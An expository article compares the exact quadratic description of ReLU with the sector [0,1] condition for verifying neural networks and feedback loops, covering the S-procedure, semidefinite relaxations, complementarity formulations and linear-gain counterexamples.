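# Exact quadratic description of ReLU compared with the sector [0,1] condition

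## Background: ReLU networks, quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, x), and it is the nonlinear part of many neural networks. To prove something about such a network with quadratic expressions, one usually describes ReLU in one of two ways. The exact description of y = max(0, x) consists of two linear inequalities and one quadratic equation. The sector condition, which is older and comes from control theory, is a single quadratic inequality that requires only that y lie between 0 and x. ReLU satisfies it, but so does the function y = x/2. Engineers use both descriptions to prove that a classifier resists small changes to its input or that a control system is stable. Some true statements about ReLU can be proved from the exact description but not from the sector condition.

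### Networks and the verification question

A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the ReLU to the result. Write x for the number just before the ReLU and y = max(0, x) for the number after it. A feed-forward network arranges neurons in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layer before. With u for the network's input, y⁰ = u and L layers of neurons, the equations are

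xᵏ = Wᵏyᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ,  yᵏ = max(0, xᵏ),  k = 1, …, L,

where Wᵏ is a matrix of weights, bᵏ is a vector of biases and the maximum acts on each entry separately. The output f(u) is one last weighted sum, of the entries of yᴸ, with no ReLU after it.

Verification means checking whether f(u) lies in a safe set for every u in a given set of inputs. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the safe outputs are those in which the correct class has the highest score. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, formulate this as maximising the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class over all allowed inputs. If the maximum is negative for every wrong class, no attacker who stays within ε can change the label.

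The maximisation is hard because the graph of ReLU is not a convex set. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on it, but their midpoint (0, ½) does not. Each neuron is either off (y = 0) or on (y = x), so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Exact methods such as integer programming have to search through these patterns, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Raghunathan and colleagues report that earlier exact solvers could take several hours or longer on a single example, even for a network of around 100 hidden neurons, but add that Tjeng and Tedrake had just made exact search much faster through preprocessing and pruning.

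Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, instead replace the activation functions with some constraints that link each x to its y. They then consider all values of u, x and y that satisfy the layer equations and these constraints. This set includes every value the real network produces, so any property that holds for the whole set also holds for the network.

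A proof from the constraints holds for every function that satisfies them, not only for ReLU. Suppose the constraints permit y = x/2. Then any proof from them also applies to a second network, with the same weights, that halves x wherever the original applies a ReLU. If this second network is unsafe, no such proof exists, even if the original is safe. Ma and Sojoudi (2020) point out in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* that success therefore shows the network is safe, but after a failure one cannot tell whether the network is unsafe or the constraints were too loose.

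### Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

A quadratic constraint on a function φ is an inequality

vᵀQv ≥ 0 with v = (x, φ(x), 1)

that holds for every x, where Q is a fixed symmetric matrix. The 1 at the end of v is easy to overlook. Fazlyab and colleagues note that the usual definition in robust control lacks it, and that they add it in order to include linear inequalities. The inequality y ≥ 0, for example, becomes 2·y·1 ≥ 0, with a matrix Q whose only nonzero entries are the two that pair y with the constant. Without the 1, every term in vᵀQv is a square or a product of signals, and y ≥ 0 has nowhere to go.

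Quadratic constraints can also describe input sets. A coordinate uⱼ lies between l and h exactly when (uⱼ − l)(uⱼ − h) ≤ 0. They can also describe a safe set defined by linear inequalities on the output, so verification becomes a matter of checking whether one quadratic function must be nonnegative whenever certain others are nonnegative or zero.

The S-procedure is the standard way to show that it must. Let f be the quadratic function in question, let g₁, …, gₚ be functions that satisfy gᵢ(v) ≥ 0, and let h₁, …, h_q be functions that satisfy hⱼ(v) = 0. Look for numbers τᵢ ≥ 0 and λⱼ of any sign such that

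r(v) = f(v) − Σ τᵢgᵢ(v) − Σ λⱼhⱼ(v) ≥ 0 for all v whatsoever.

If such numbers exist, f(v) ≥ 0 at every point v that satisfies the constraints, because f(v) = r(v) + Σ τᵢgᵢ(v) + Σ λⱼhⱼ(v) and none of the three terms is negative there. The first is nonnegative by the choice of the numbers, the second because each τᵢ and each gᵢ(v) is nonnegative, and the third is zero.

The weights τᵢ and λⱼ are called multipliers. Each τᵢ must be nonnegative, because with a negative τᵢ the term τᵢgᵢ(v) could be negative when gᵢ(v) ≥ 0, and f(v) ≥ 0 would no longer follow. Each λⱼ can have any sign, because λⱼhⱼ(v) is zero whenever hⱼ(v) = 0. Equivalently, hⱼ = 0 can be written as two inequalities, hⱼ ≥ 0 and −hⱼ ≥ 0, each with its own nonnegative multiplier. Then λⱼ is the difference of these two multipliers, which can be any real number.

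A single ReLU is enough to see the rule at work. Its output is either 0 or x, so y(x − y) = 0, and in particular y(x − y) ≥ 0. To prove y² ≤ x², write

x² − y² = 2·y(x − y) + (x − y)².

The multiplier is 2, the remainder is a square, and the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 was all that the proof needed. Now take the claim x² ≤ y² + (x − y)², which is also true of ReLU. Here

y² + (x − y)² − x² = −2·y(x − y),

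with multiplier −2 and no remainder. This is a valid proof from the equality and an invalid one from the inequality. Nor could a cleverer choice of multiplier rescue it, because y = x/2 satisfies the inequality and makes the right-hand side of the claim only x²/2.

The S-procedure can also miss things that do follow from the constraints. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, give the example of two numbers a and b with a² ≥ 1, b² ≥ 1, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. Obviously ab ≥ 1. But the remainder in the S-procedure would be

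ab − 1 − τ₁(a² − 1) − τ₂(b² − 1) − τ₃a − τ₄b,

and a positive τ₁ or τ₂ makes this negative for large a or large b. With τ₁ = τ₂ = 0 it equals −1 at a = b = 0. So no multipliers work.

Yakubovich proved in 1971 that for a single inequality g ≥ 0, with g strictly positive somewhere, the multiplier always exists if the conclusion is true. Finsler had proved a similar result for a single equality in 1937. If one quadratic form is positive at every nonzero point where another form vanishes, then adding some multiple of the second form, positive or negative, makes the first positive definite. A network has several constraints for every neuron, so neither theorem covers it in general. Even when the constraints describe ReLU exactly, the S-procedure can fail to prove a true conclusion. This loss is separate from the one caused by loose constraints, which admit functions other than ReLU.

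### Semidefinite programs

We can find multipliers by inspection for one neuron, but for a network we need a computer. The computer can find them because the search is a convex problem.

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of the variables z₁, …, zₘ subject to the constraint that F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + zₘFₘ is positive semidefinite, where the matrices Fᵢ are fixed. Control engineers call this constraint a linear matrix inequality. If all the Fᵢ are diagonal, the constraint reduces to a list of linear inequalities and the problem becomes a linear program, as Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) observe in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*.

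The remainder r in the S-procedure is a quadratic function, so it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients, with the linear and constant terms in an extra row and column, is positive semidefinite. The multipliers τᵢ enter that matrix linearly, and the conditions τᵢ ≥ 0 are also linear, so finding the multipliers is a semidefinite program. If the claim is that some output stays below d, then d also enters linearly, and the program can find the smallest d that this method can prove from these constraints.

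The ReLU example shows this in miniature. Suppose we want the smallest γ for which y² ≤ γx² follows from y(x − y) ≥ 0. The remainder is

γx² − τxy + (τ − 1)y²,

whose matrix has rows (γ, −τ/2) and (−τ/2, τ − 1). It is positive semidefinite when γ ≥ 0, τ ≥ 1 and γ(τ − 1) ≥ τ²/4. The smallest possible γ is 1, at τ = 2, which recovers the proof above. For a whole network the matrix has a row for each input and each neuron, plus one for the constant. Interior-point methods, which Nesterov and Nemirovskii extended to such problems in 1988, solve them in polynomial time, although a polynomial can still be a lot of work when the network is large.

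### Sectors and the absolute-stability problem

For two numbers α ≤ β, a function y = φ(x) belongs to the sector [α, β] if

(y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0 for every x.

One factor must be nonnegative and the other nonpositive, so y lies between αx and βx. With α = 0 and β = 1, the condition becomes y(y − x) ≤ 0, which is the example's inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 multiplied by −1.

The condition comes from a problem that engineers in the Soviet Union worked on in the 1940s. They had control systems whose dynamics were linear except for one component, typically in the actuator. In modern notation, with s for the state of the system,

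ds/dt = As − By,  x = Cs,  y = φ(x, t).

The engineer knows the matrices A, B and C, but knows only that φ lies in some sector. *Phase of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) describes the Lur'e problem as finding a condition under which the loop is stable for every such φ. *Nonlinear integral extension of PID control with improved convergence* (2024) calls the problem by its other name, the absolute stability problem, and allows φ to change over time.

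Lur'e, Postnikov and others approached this problem with Lyapunov's method, which looks for a function of the state that is positive away from rest and decreases along every trajectory. The decrease has to hold only for those y that the sector allows, and the S-procedure handles conditional inequalities of this kind. Derinkuyu and Pınar date the procedure to a 1944 work by Lur'e and Postnikov, who used it without theoretical justification; Yakubovich's theorem came 27 years later. According to Boyd and colleagues, the resulting conditions were linear matrix inequalities, though not yet called that. Lur'e and the others reduced these conditions to polynomial inequalities and checked them by hand, which limited the work to systems of second or third order.

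In the early 1960s Yakubovich, Popov, Kalman and others replaced the algebraic conditions with graphical tests, the best known of which is the circle criterion. It uses the curve that the frequency response of the linear part, C(iωI − A)⁻¹B, traces in the complex plane as ω varies. If the feedback were a constant gain, y = kx, the older Nyquist criterion would determine stability from how the curve winds around the point −1/k. *On the Nyquist Criterion and the Scaled Relative Graph for SISO systems* (2025) treats this as the special case of the Lur'e system in which φ is a number. For a whole sector [α, β] with 0 < α < β, and a linear part that is stable by itself, the circle criterion replaces the point with a disc whose diameter runs from −1/α to −1/β. The loop is stable if the curve neither enters nor encircles the disc. As α shrinks to 0 the disc grows into a half-plane, so for the sector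 [0, 1] the condition is that the curve stays to the right of the vertical line through −1.

The diameter of the disc is made up of the points −1/k for the linear gains k in the sector. A nonlinear function in the sector can make a loop unstable even if the loop is stable for all of these gains, so a guarantee for the whole sector has to cover the nonlinear functions too. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that stability for every linear gain in the sector implies stability for every nonlinear function in it, but counterexamples later refuted this.

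The sector condition admits many functions, which is desirable in the Lur'e problem because the engineer does not know φ and wants a guarantee that holds for every function in the sector. In a ReLU network the activation function is known, so a description that also admits other functions discards information.

### The two descriptions of ReLU

The exact description of a ReLU neuron is

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(y − x) = 0.

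The complementarity equality y(y − x) = 0 has two solutions, y = 0 and y = x, and the sign constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x rule out the smaller one. When x = 3, the constraint y ≥ x removes y = 0, and when x = −3, the constraint y ≥ 0 removes y = −3. The sector condition weakens the equality to y(y − x) ≤ 0 and drops the sign constraints. Because the equality implies the sector condition, *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (2021) omits the sector condition as redundant.

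Raghunathan and colleagues brought the exact description into semidefinite verification in 2018. This description, which they call their key insight, lets them rewrite the worst-case attack as an optimisation problem with only linear and quadratic constraints. They then replace the products of variables with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, which is a moment relaxation. Their relaxation extends to any number of hidden layers, whereas an earlier semidefinite relaxation could handle only one. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it gave non-trivial guarantees at ε = 0.1 for a moderate-size network that had been trained against attacks but not for this method of certification. At about the same time, Tjeng and Tedrake used exact search to obtain guarantees at the same ε.

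A year later, Fazlyab and colleagues expressed both descriptions as quadratic constraints. Their framework is meant for activation functions in general, and it uses sector conditions and slope bounds for smooth ones such as the hyperbolic tangent. They observe that ReLU lies exactly on the boundary of the sector [0, 1], so the inequality can become an equality, and they credit the three exact constraints to the 2018 paper. They state these constraints for the more general function y = max(αx, βx), with (y − αx)(y − βx) = 0, y ≥ αx and y ≥ βx, which also covers the leaky ReLU, a variant with a small positive slope for negative x. In their companion paper, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019), they write out the weighted sum for the ordinary ReLU, with a real multiplier for each equality and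 a nonnegative one for each inequality.

Both papers add a further constraint for each pair of neurons i and j,

(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ),

which holds because the slope between any two points on the ReLU graph is between 0 and 1. It belongs to neither description of the single neuron. The three exact constraints themselves have stayed in use: *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) encodes each ReLU with them, and so does *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025).

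## The input–output pairs that each description admits

A constraint on one neuron admits a set of points (x, y) in the plane. The graph of ReLU is a bent line that follows the horizontal axis for negative x and the diagonal y = x for positive x. Every valid description of ReLU admits all the points on this graph, but descriptions differ in which other points they admit.

### Four sets in the plane

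The lines y = 0 and y = x divide the plane into four regions. Both quadratic constraints have the factors y and y − x, whose signs determine which region a point lies in.

The sector condition y(y − x) ≤ 0 keeps y between 0 and x. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy it fill two wedges, one to the right of the origin and one to the left, which meet only at the origin because x = 0 forces y = 0.

The complementarity equality y(y − x) = 0 holds exactly on the lines y = 0 and y = x. Two half-lines in this set are not part of the ReLU graph, namely y = 0 for x > 0 and y = x for x < 0. Together with the origin, they form the graph of min(0, x) = −ReLU(−x).

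The sign constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x hold at exactly the points on or above the ReLU graph. These points form the smallest convex set that contains the graph, because any point (x, y) that satisfies both constraints is the midpoint of (2(x − y), 0) and (2y, 2y), which both lie on the graph. Any linear inequality that ReLU satisfies at every x therefore also holds at (x, y), so adding more such inequalities would not exclude any points.

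The three exact constraints together leave only the graph of ReLU. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls y ≥ 0 positivity, y ≥ x positive complement and y(y − x) = 0 complementarity. It also lists positive homogeneity, max(0, βx) = β·max(0, x) for every β ≥ 0. If a point belongs to one of the four sets, so does every positive multiple of that point, so two vertical slices, one on each side of the origin, are enough to describe each set. At x = 2, the sector condition allows every y from 0 to 2, the equality allows only 0 and 2, and the sign constraints allow every y from 2 upwards. At x = −2, the sector condition allows every y from −2 to 0, the equality allows only −2 and 0, and the sign constraints allow every y from 0 upwards.

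### Why the exact description leaves only ReLU

The argument given for x = 3 and x = −3 works for every x. The sign constraints rule out the smaller of the two candidates, y = 0 and y = x, and the candidates coincide at x = 0, so y = max(0, x). Conversely, max(0, x) satisfies all three constraints because it is at least 0, at least x, and equal to one of them.

Each constraint is necessary. Without y ≥ x the description would admit (2, 0), without y ≥ 0 it would admit (−2, −2), and without the equality it would admit (2, 3).

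For a layer of neurons, the same argument applies to each entry of the vectors x and y. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024) state the result in this vector form in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*. A semialgebraic set is defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and here the polynomials have degree at most two.

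### The sector condition becomes exact once the sign constraints are added

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, writes ReLU with an inequality in place of the equality:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(y − x) ≤ 0.

The sector condition together with the sign constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x is just as exact. The sign constraints make both factors nonnegative, so y(y − x) ≥ 0. The sector condition requires y(y − x) ≤ 0. The product must therefore be zero, and the earlier argument gives y = max(0, x).

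The equality y(y − x) = 0 is equivalent to the two inequalities y(y − x) ≤ 0 and y(y − x) ≥ 0. The first is the sector condition, and the sign constraints imply the second. The exact description therefore admits the same input–output pairs as the sector condition combined with the sign constraints. The choice between the equality and the sector inequality can still matter in a proof that never uses the sign constraints, or in a convex relaxation that weakens the link between y and the product y(y − x).

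Each sign constraint removes the incorrect outputs from one half of the double wedge. For positive x, the constraint y ≥ x reduces the interval [0, x] to the point y = x, while y ≥ 0 removes nothing. For negative x, y ≥ 0 leaves only y = 0, while y ≥ x removes nothing. Adding only y ≥ 0 to the sector condition therefore gives the correct output for every negative x but keeps the whole wedge for positive x.

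With several neurons there is a further choice, because one can impose the sector condition on each neuron or on their sum. The vector definition in Fazlyab and colleagues uses a single inequality, which for the sector [0, 1] is

Σ yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0.

On its own, the condition on the sum is weaker than the separate conditions. For example, two neurons with inputs x = (2, 2) and outputs y = (2.4, 1) have products 0.96 and −1, so the sum is negative even though 2.4 lies outside the wedge. With the sign constraints, the sum condition is as strong as the separate conditions, because no product can be negative and a sum of at most zero then forces every product to be zero.

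How much the two descriptions differ also depends on what we know about x. If bounds on the network's input show that x is never negative for a neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues replace the sector [0, 1] with [1, 1], which gives (y − x)² ≤ 0 and hence y = x. If the bounds show that x is always negative, they use [0, 0], which gives y = 0. The narrowed sector is exact for these neurons without any sign constraint, so the extra points remain only for neurons where x can take either sign.

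### Eight points tested against each constraint

The table takes eight points from the slices at x = 2 and x = −2.

| Point (x, y) | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ x | y(y − x) | Equality | Sector | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | nothing: on the ReLU graph |
| (2, 1) | yes | no | −1 | no | yes | y ≥ x and the equality |
| (2, 0) | yes | no | 0 | yes | yes | y ≥ x |
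| (−2, 0) | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | nothing: on the ReLU graph |
| (−2, −1) | no | yes | −1 | no | yes | y ≥ 0 and the equality |
| (−2, −2) | no | yes | 0 | yes | yes | y ≥ 0 |
| (2, 3) | yes | yes | 3 | no | no | the equality and the sector condition |
| (−2, 1) | yes | yes | 3 | no | no | the equality and the sector condition |

The sector condition admits six of these points, four of which are not on the ReLU graph. The points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) belong to the linear gain y = x/2, and either the equality or a sign constraint excludes them. The points (2, 0) and (−2, −2) belong to the flipped ReLU, and only a sign constraint excludes them. The sign constraints admit the two points above the graph, (2, 3) and (−2, 1), but the equality and the sector condition each exclude them.

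None of the eight points lies below both lines, where y and y − x are both negative. A point there, such as (2, −1), fails every constraint in the table.

### From points to functions

A function satisfies a constraint if every point of its graph does. For the sector condition there is a simple way to write all such functions:

y = k(x)·x, with 0 ≤ k(x) ≤ 1 for every x.

To prove this, take x ≠ 0 and set k = y/x. Dividing y(y − x) ≤ 0 by x² gives k(k − 1) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when k lies between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the condition forces y = 0, so y = kx holds for any k.

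Control theorists often define the sector through this ratio. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020) requires that y/x lie between two constants and separately assumes that the function is zero at zero. *Frequency Response of Uncertain Systems* uses the inequality 0 ≤ xy ≤ kx² with a constant k. For k = 1, this is equivalent to y(y − x) ≤ 0 at every nonzero x. At x = 0, it holds for every y, so this definition also needs a separate assumption. The form y(y − x) ≤ 0 does not need one because it already implies y = 0 when x = 0.

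A constant k gives a linear gain, but k can also vary with x. The hyperbolic tangent is in the sector because tanh(x)/x is always between 0 and 1. So is y = x·sin²(x), whose slope takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values as x grows. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-time Lure Systems with Slope-restricted Odd Monotonic Nonlinearities* (2015) describes this freedom in the slope as a drawback of sector bounds. A function in the sector need not be continuous. Conversely, a slope between 0 and 1 implies the sector condition only if the function is zero at zero. The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere but equals ½ at x = 0, so it is outside the sector.

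The sector condition allows even more freedom in a network, because it applies to each pair (x, y) separately. Every neuron can have its own k, and k can change from one network input u to the next, even if the neuron's x stays the same. ReLU corresponds to the single choice of k = 1 for positive x and k = 0 for negative x.

The complementarity equality restricts k(x) to 0 or 1. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive this by allowing the multiplier on the product y(x − y) to take either sign. The zero function, the identity y = x, ReLU and the flipped ReLU all satisfy the equality. So does every function that jumps between the lines y = 0 and y = x, such as the one that returns x when |x| > 1 and 0 otherwise.

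If we require continuity, only the four named functions remain. On the positive half-line, y/x is continuous and takes only the values 0 and 1, so it is constant there. The same holds on the negative half-line, and two choices on each side make four functions. Requiring the slope to lie between 0 and 1 implies continuity, so it also leaves only these four. The sector condition with the same slope requirement still allows every linear gain between 0 and 1.

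The sign constraints alone admit every function that is never below ReLU. Examples are |x|, eˣ and the softplus function log(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation to ReLU.

### ReLU as a complementarity problem

Work on mechanics and optimisation uses a more compact notation for the exact description:

0 ≤ y ⊥ y − x ≥ 0.

For two vectors a and b, the notation 0 ≤ a ⊥ b ≥ 0 means that both have nonnegative entries and that aᵀb = 0. Since no term of aᵀb can be negative, at least one of aᵢ and bᵢ is zero for each i.

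*Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses this notation to connect ReLU networks with models of physical contact. In such a model, a is the force between a robot and a surface, and b is the gap between them. The surface cannot pull on the robot, the robot cannot pass through the surface, and the force is nonzero only when the gap is zero. For a ReLU neuron, y corresponds to the force and y − x to the gap.

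A linear complementarity problem is to find, for a given matrix F and vector q, a vector λ such that 0 ≤ λ ⊥ Fλ + q ≥ 0. For one ReLU, F = 1 and q = −x, and the only solution is λ = max(0, x). For a whole network, Aydinoglu and colleagues stack the outputs of all neurons into λ. The matrix F then has ones on its diagonal, the negated weights below it and zeros above. By a standard theorem, the problem has exactly one solution for every q if every principal submatrix of F (one that keeps the same rows as columns) has a positive determinant. Here every such determinant is 1, so for each input u exactly one list of neuron outputs satisfies all the constraints, and it is the list that the network computes.

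This uniqueness can fail when neurons feed back into themselves without delay. Consider a single neuron whose input is x = y + c, with c fixed. The exact description becomes y ≥ 0, c ≤ 0 and yc = 0. If c is negative, the only solution is y = 0. If c is zero, every y ≥ 0 is a solution, and if c is positive, there is none. The constraints still describe ReLU exactly, because the loop equation y = max(0, y + c) has these same solutions. Nishinaka and colleagues study feedback systems in which the outputs y contribute a term Dy to the neuron inputs. They assume the norm of the matrix D is below 1, which guarantees a unique solution.

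The same conditions also arise from a minimisation. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents a method for verifying networks, describes max(0, x) as the nonnegative number closest to x, that is, as the solution of

minimise ½(y − x)² subject to y ≥ 0.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions characterise the solution of such a problem. They introduce a number μ ≥ 0 for the constraint y ≥ 0 and require y − x − μ = 0 and μy = 0. Substituting μ = y − x into μ ≥ 0 and μy = 0 gives y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. These two conditions and y ≥ 0 make up the exact description.

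In optimisation models, complementarity constraints can replace the binary variable for each ReLU. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) finds that this formulation scales much better for larger networks, but the solver can guarantee only a local optimum. This is a serious limitation for verification, because the solver may miss a worse input.

### Splitting the input into two nonnegative parts

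Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, replace the pair (x, y) by

λ⁺ = y and λ⁻ = y − x.

The neuron's input is then x = λ⁺ − λ⁻, and the exact description becomes λ⁺ ≥ 0, λ⁻ ≥ 0 and λ⁺λ⁻ = 0. Any number can be written as the difference of two nonnegative numbers in many ways. For example, 2 is 2 − 0, 3 − 1 and 10 − 8. The sign constraints allow all of these, but the zero product requires at least one of the two numbers to be zero, so λ⁺ is the positive part of x and λ⁻ is the size of its negative part.

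In these coordinates, the sign constraints give the quadrant where both parts are nonnegative. The sector condition gives the two quadrants where the parts have opposite signs, including their edges. The complementarity equality gives the two axes, and ReLU is the boundary of the nonnegative quadrant.

A small network from an appendix to *E-Globe* shows how the extra points affect an output. It has one input u between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons, with

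x₁ = 2u − 1,  x₂ = ½ − u,  f(u) = y₁ − 2y₂ + 0.1.

Since x₂ = −x₁/2, the term 2y₂ equals max(0, −x₁), which is λ⁻ for the first neuron. The output is therefore λ⁺ − λ⁻ + 0.1 = x₁ + 0.1 = 2u − 0.9, and its smallest value is −2.9, at u = −1.

We keep u = −1, so that x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 1.5, and replace each ReLU by a description. Under the sector condition, y₁ can be anything from −3 to 0 and y₂ anything from 0 to 1.5, so the output can be anything from −5.9 to 0.1. The complementarity equality allows only the outputs −5.9, −2.9 and 0.1. The lowest output is the same as under the sector condition because it comes from y₁ = −3 and y₂ = 1.5, which also satisfy the equality. The sign constraints alone put no upper limit on y₂ and hence no lower limit on the output. Combining them with either quadratic constraint leaves −2.9 as the only output.

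## Why the sector condition cannot separate ReLU from linear gains

The double wedge of the sector condition contains the line y = kx for every k between 0 and 1, so anything proved from the condition alone must also hold for these linear gains.

A certificate that uses only the sector condition to describe the neurons applies to every function that satisfies the condition, so its conclusion still holds when we replace each ReLU with a linear gain in [0,1]. If the conclusion is false for even one choice of these gains, no such certificate exists.

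The conclusion does not follow from the assumptions, so no method can prove it from them. This applies to the S-procedure with quadratic functions, and also to higher-degree polynomials, more elaborate Lyapunov functions and a finer subdivision of the input set. If a solver reports success on such a property, there is a numerical error or a mistake in the encoding.

A certificate also uses the weights, the biases and the set of allowed inputs, which are the same in the network with gains. Bounds on the neuron inputs, however, may not hold in that network. Suppose a second neuron has the input x₂ = y₁ + 0.1. Since a ReLU output is never negative, a preprocessing step may report x₂ ≥ 0.1, and the verifier may then treat the second neuron as always on. With gain 1 and x₁ = −1, x₂ is −0.9, which violates the bound, so the argument does not apply to a certificate that relies on it. Such a certificate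 uses y₁ ≥ 0 as well as the sector condition.

### The substitution test

This argument lets us test a property in practice by replacing each ReLU with a gain between 0 and 1, possibly different for each neuron, and looking for gains that make the property fail. With these gains, a feed-forward network becomes an affine function of its input u, and we can find its minimum over a box by hand. A feedback loop becomes a linear system, and we can compute its eigenvalues.

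In the earlier two-neuron network, whose smallest output is −2.9, setting both gains to 1 gives an output of −5.9 at u = −1. The sector condition allows these gains, so no sector certificate can prove a lower bound above −5.9, such as −3.

For a feed-forward network and a property that concerns one input at a time, the test is complete, meaning that if no choice of gains violates the property, the property follows from the sector conditions. To see why, suppose that at some input u there are values of x and y that satisfy every sector condition but violate the property. Set k = y/x for each neuron with x ≠ 0, and k = 0 for the others. The network with these gains produces the same values at u, so it also violates the property. Even when the property follows from the sector conditions, the S-procedure may still not find a proof.

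A full check can take a lot of computation. For a fixed u, the output of a feed-forward network is linear in each gain when the others are fixed, so its extreme values occur when every gain is 0 or 1. This leaves 2ⁿ combinations to check for n neurons, the same as the number of on–off patterns in the ReLU network. The check can stop as soon as one combination fails.

When a verifier fails to find a proof, finding linear gains in [0,1] that violate the property shows that the sector condition is too loose to prove it, whether or not the network is safe. More computing time will not help, and the only remedy is to add constraints.

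### Two properties of a single neuron

The sector condition cannot prove even the simplest such property of ReLU, that its output is nonnegative. The condition also allows the linear gain y = kx with k = 1, which gives y = −1 at x = −1. The exact description includes y ≥ 0 as a constraint.

The same failure appears in networks that add ReLU outputs with positive weights. For example, ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) equals |u|, which is never negative. If the same gain k replaces both ReLUs, the sum is ku − ku = 0, so the test shows no failure. With gains of 1 and 0, the sum is u, which is negative at u = −1. It therefore helps to try unequal gains before concluding that a property passes.

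The second example concerns the size of an output. Let

f = ReLU(x) − x/2.

Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2. This function equals x/2 for positive x and −x/2 for negative x, so f(x) = |x|/2 and f(x)² ≥ x²/4. Replacing the ReLU with the linear gain k = ½ gives f(x) = 0 for every x, and the inequality fails wherever x is not zero. This gain also satisfies the sector [0,1] condition, so the condition cannot prove the inequality.

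The exact description proves it in one line. With y for the ReLU output,

f² − x²/4 = (y − x/2)² − x²/4 = y(y − x) = 0.

The sector condition y(y − x) ≤ 0 gives the upper bound f² ≤ x²/4, which is tight because ReLU attains it at every x. The lower bound needs the opposite inequality, y(y − x) ≥ 0, which follows from the equality y(y − x) = 0 but not from the sector condition. The earlier claim x² ≤ y² + (x − y)², which required a negative multiplier, is this lower bound multiplied by 2.

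In this example, a gain of k gives f² = (k − ½)²x², so the lower bound holds at k = 0 and k = 1 but fails for every k in between. Checking only the end values is enough for a bound on an output, but not for this lower bound, because f² is quadratic in k. At k = ½, f² is zero, so the sector condition does not imply f² ≥ cx² for any positive c.

Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden neurons can compute the same f as ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x). The sector condition allows both ReLUs to be replaced by the same linear gain, which again makes the output zero. Showing that a detector responds to every sufficiently large input requires a positive lower bound on |f|, and the sector condition gives none here.

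### A feedback loop that fails between the end values

In a feedback loop, the failing gain can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. Take a loop with one ReLU and a state of three numbers:

ds₁/dt = s₂,  ds₂/dt = s₃,  ds₃/dt = −0.005s₁ − 0.1s₂ − 0.1s₃ − y,

x = 98.995s₁ + 9.9s₂ + 9.9s₃.

With y = kx, the loop is linear. It is stable exactly when every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part. At k = 0 and k = 1 the polynomials are

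p³ + 0.1p² + 0.1p + 0.005 and p³ + 10p² + 10p + 99.

By the Routh test, a cubic p³ + ap² + bp + c passes if a, b and c are positive and ab > c. Both polynomials pass, the first because 0.01 > 0.005 and the second because 100 > 99. The coefficients depend linearly on k, so at k = ½ each coefficient is the average of the two:

p³ + 5.05p² + 5.05p + 49.5025.

Here ab is 25.5025, which is less than 49.5025, so the loop is unstable. Two of its roots are about 0.32 ± 2.93i, so the corresponding oscillation doubles in size roughly every 2.2 units of time. By the same calculation, the loop is unstable for every gain k from about 0.00005 to about 0.99.

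A ReLU acts as a gain of 0 or 1, and this loop is stable with either gain. No sector certificate can prove that the ReLU loop is stable, but the loop may still be stable. Stability at each gain does not guarantee this, because the ReLU loop switches between the two linear systems, and switching between stable systems can produce trajectories that grow.

Three state variables are the fewest for which this can happen with one neuron. A quadratic p² + ap + b passes the stability test exactly when a and b are positive, so the average of two quadratics that pass also passes.

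For feedback loops, passing the test also no longer guarantees stability, because the counterexamples to Aizerman's conjecture pass it for every constant gain but are unstable for some other function in the sector.

### Slope restrictions admit the same gains

Adding a slope restriction to the sector condition excludes functions such as x·sin²(x), but it still allows linear gains. ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, and the same is true of y = kx for any k between 0 and 1. Both single-neuron properties and the loop above fail with a single constant gain, so they cannot be proved from the sector and slope conditions together.

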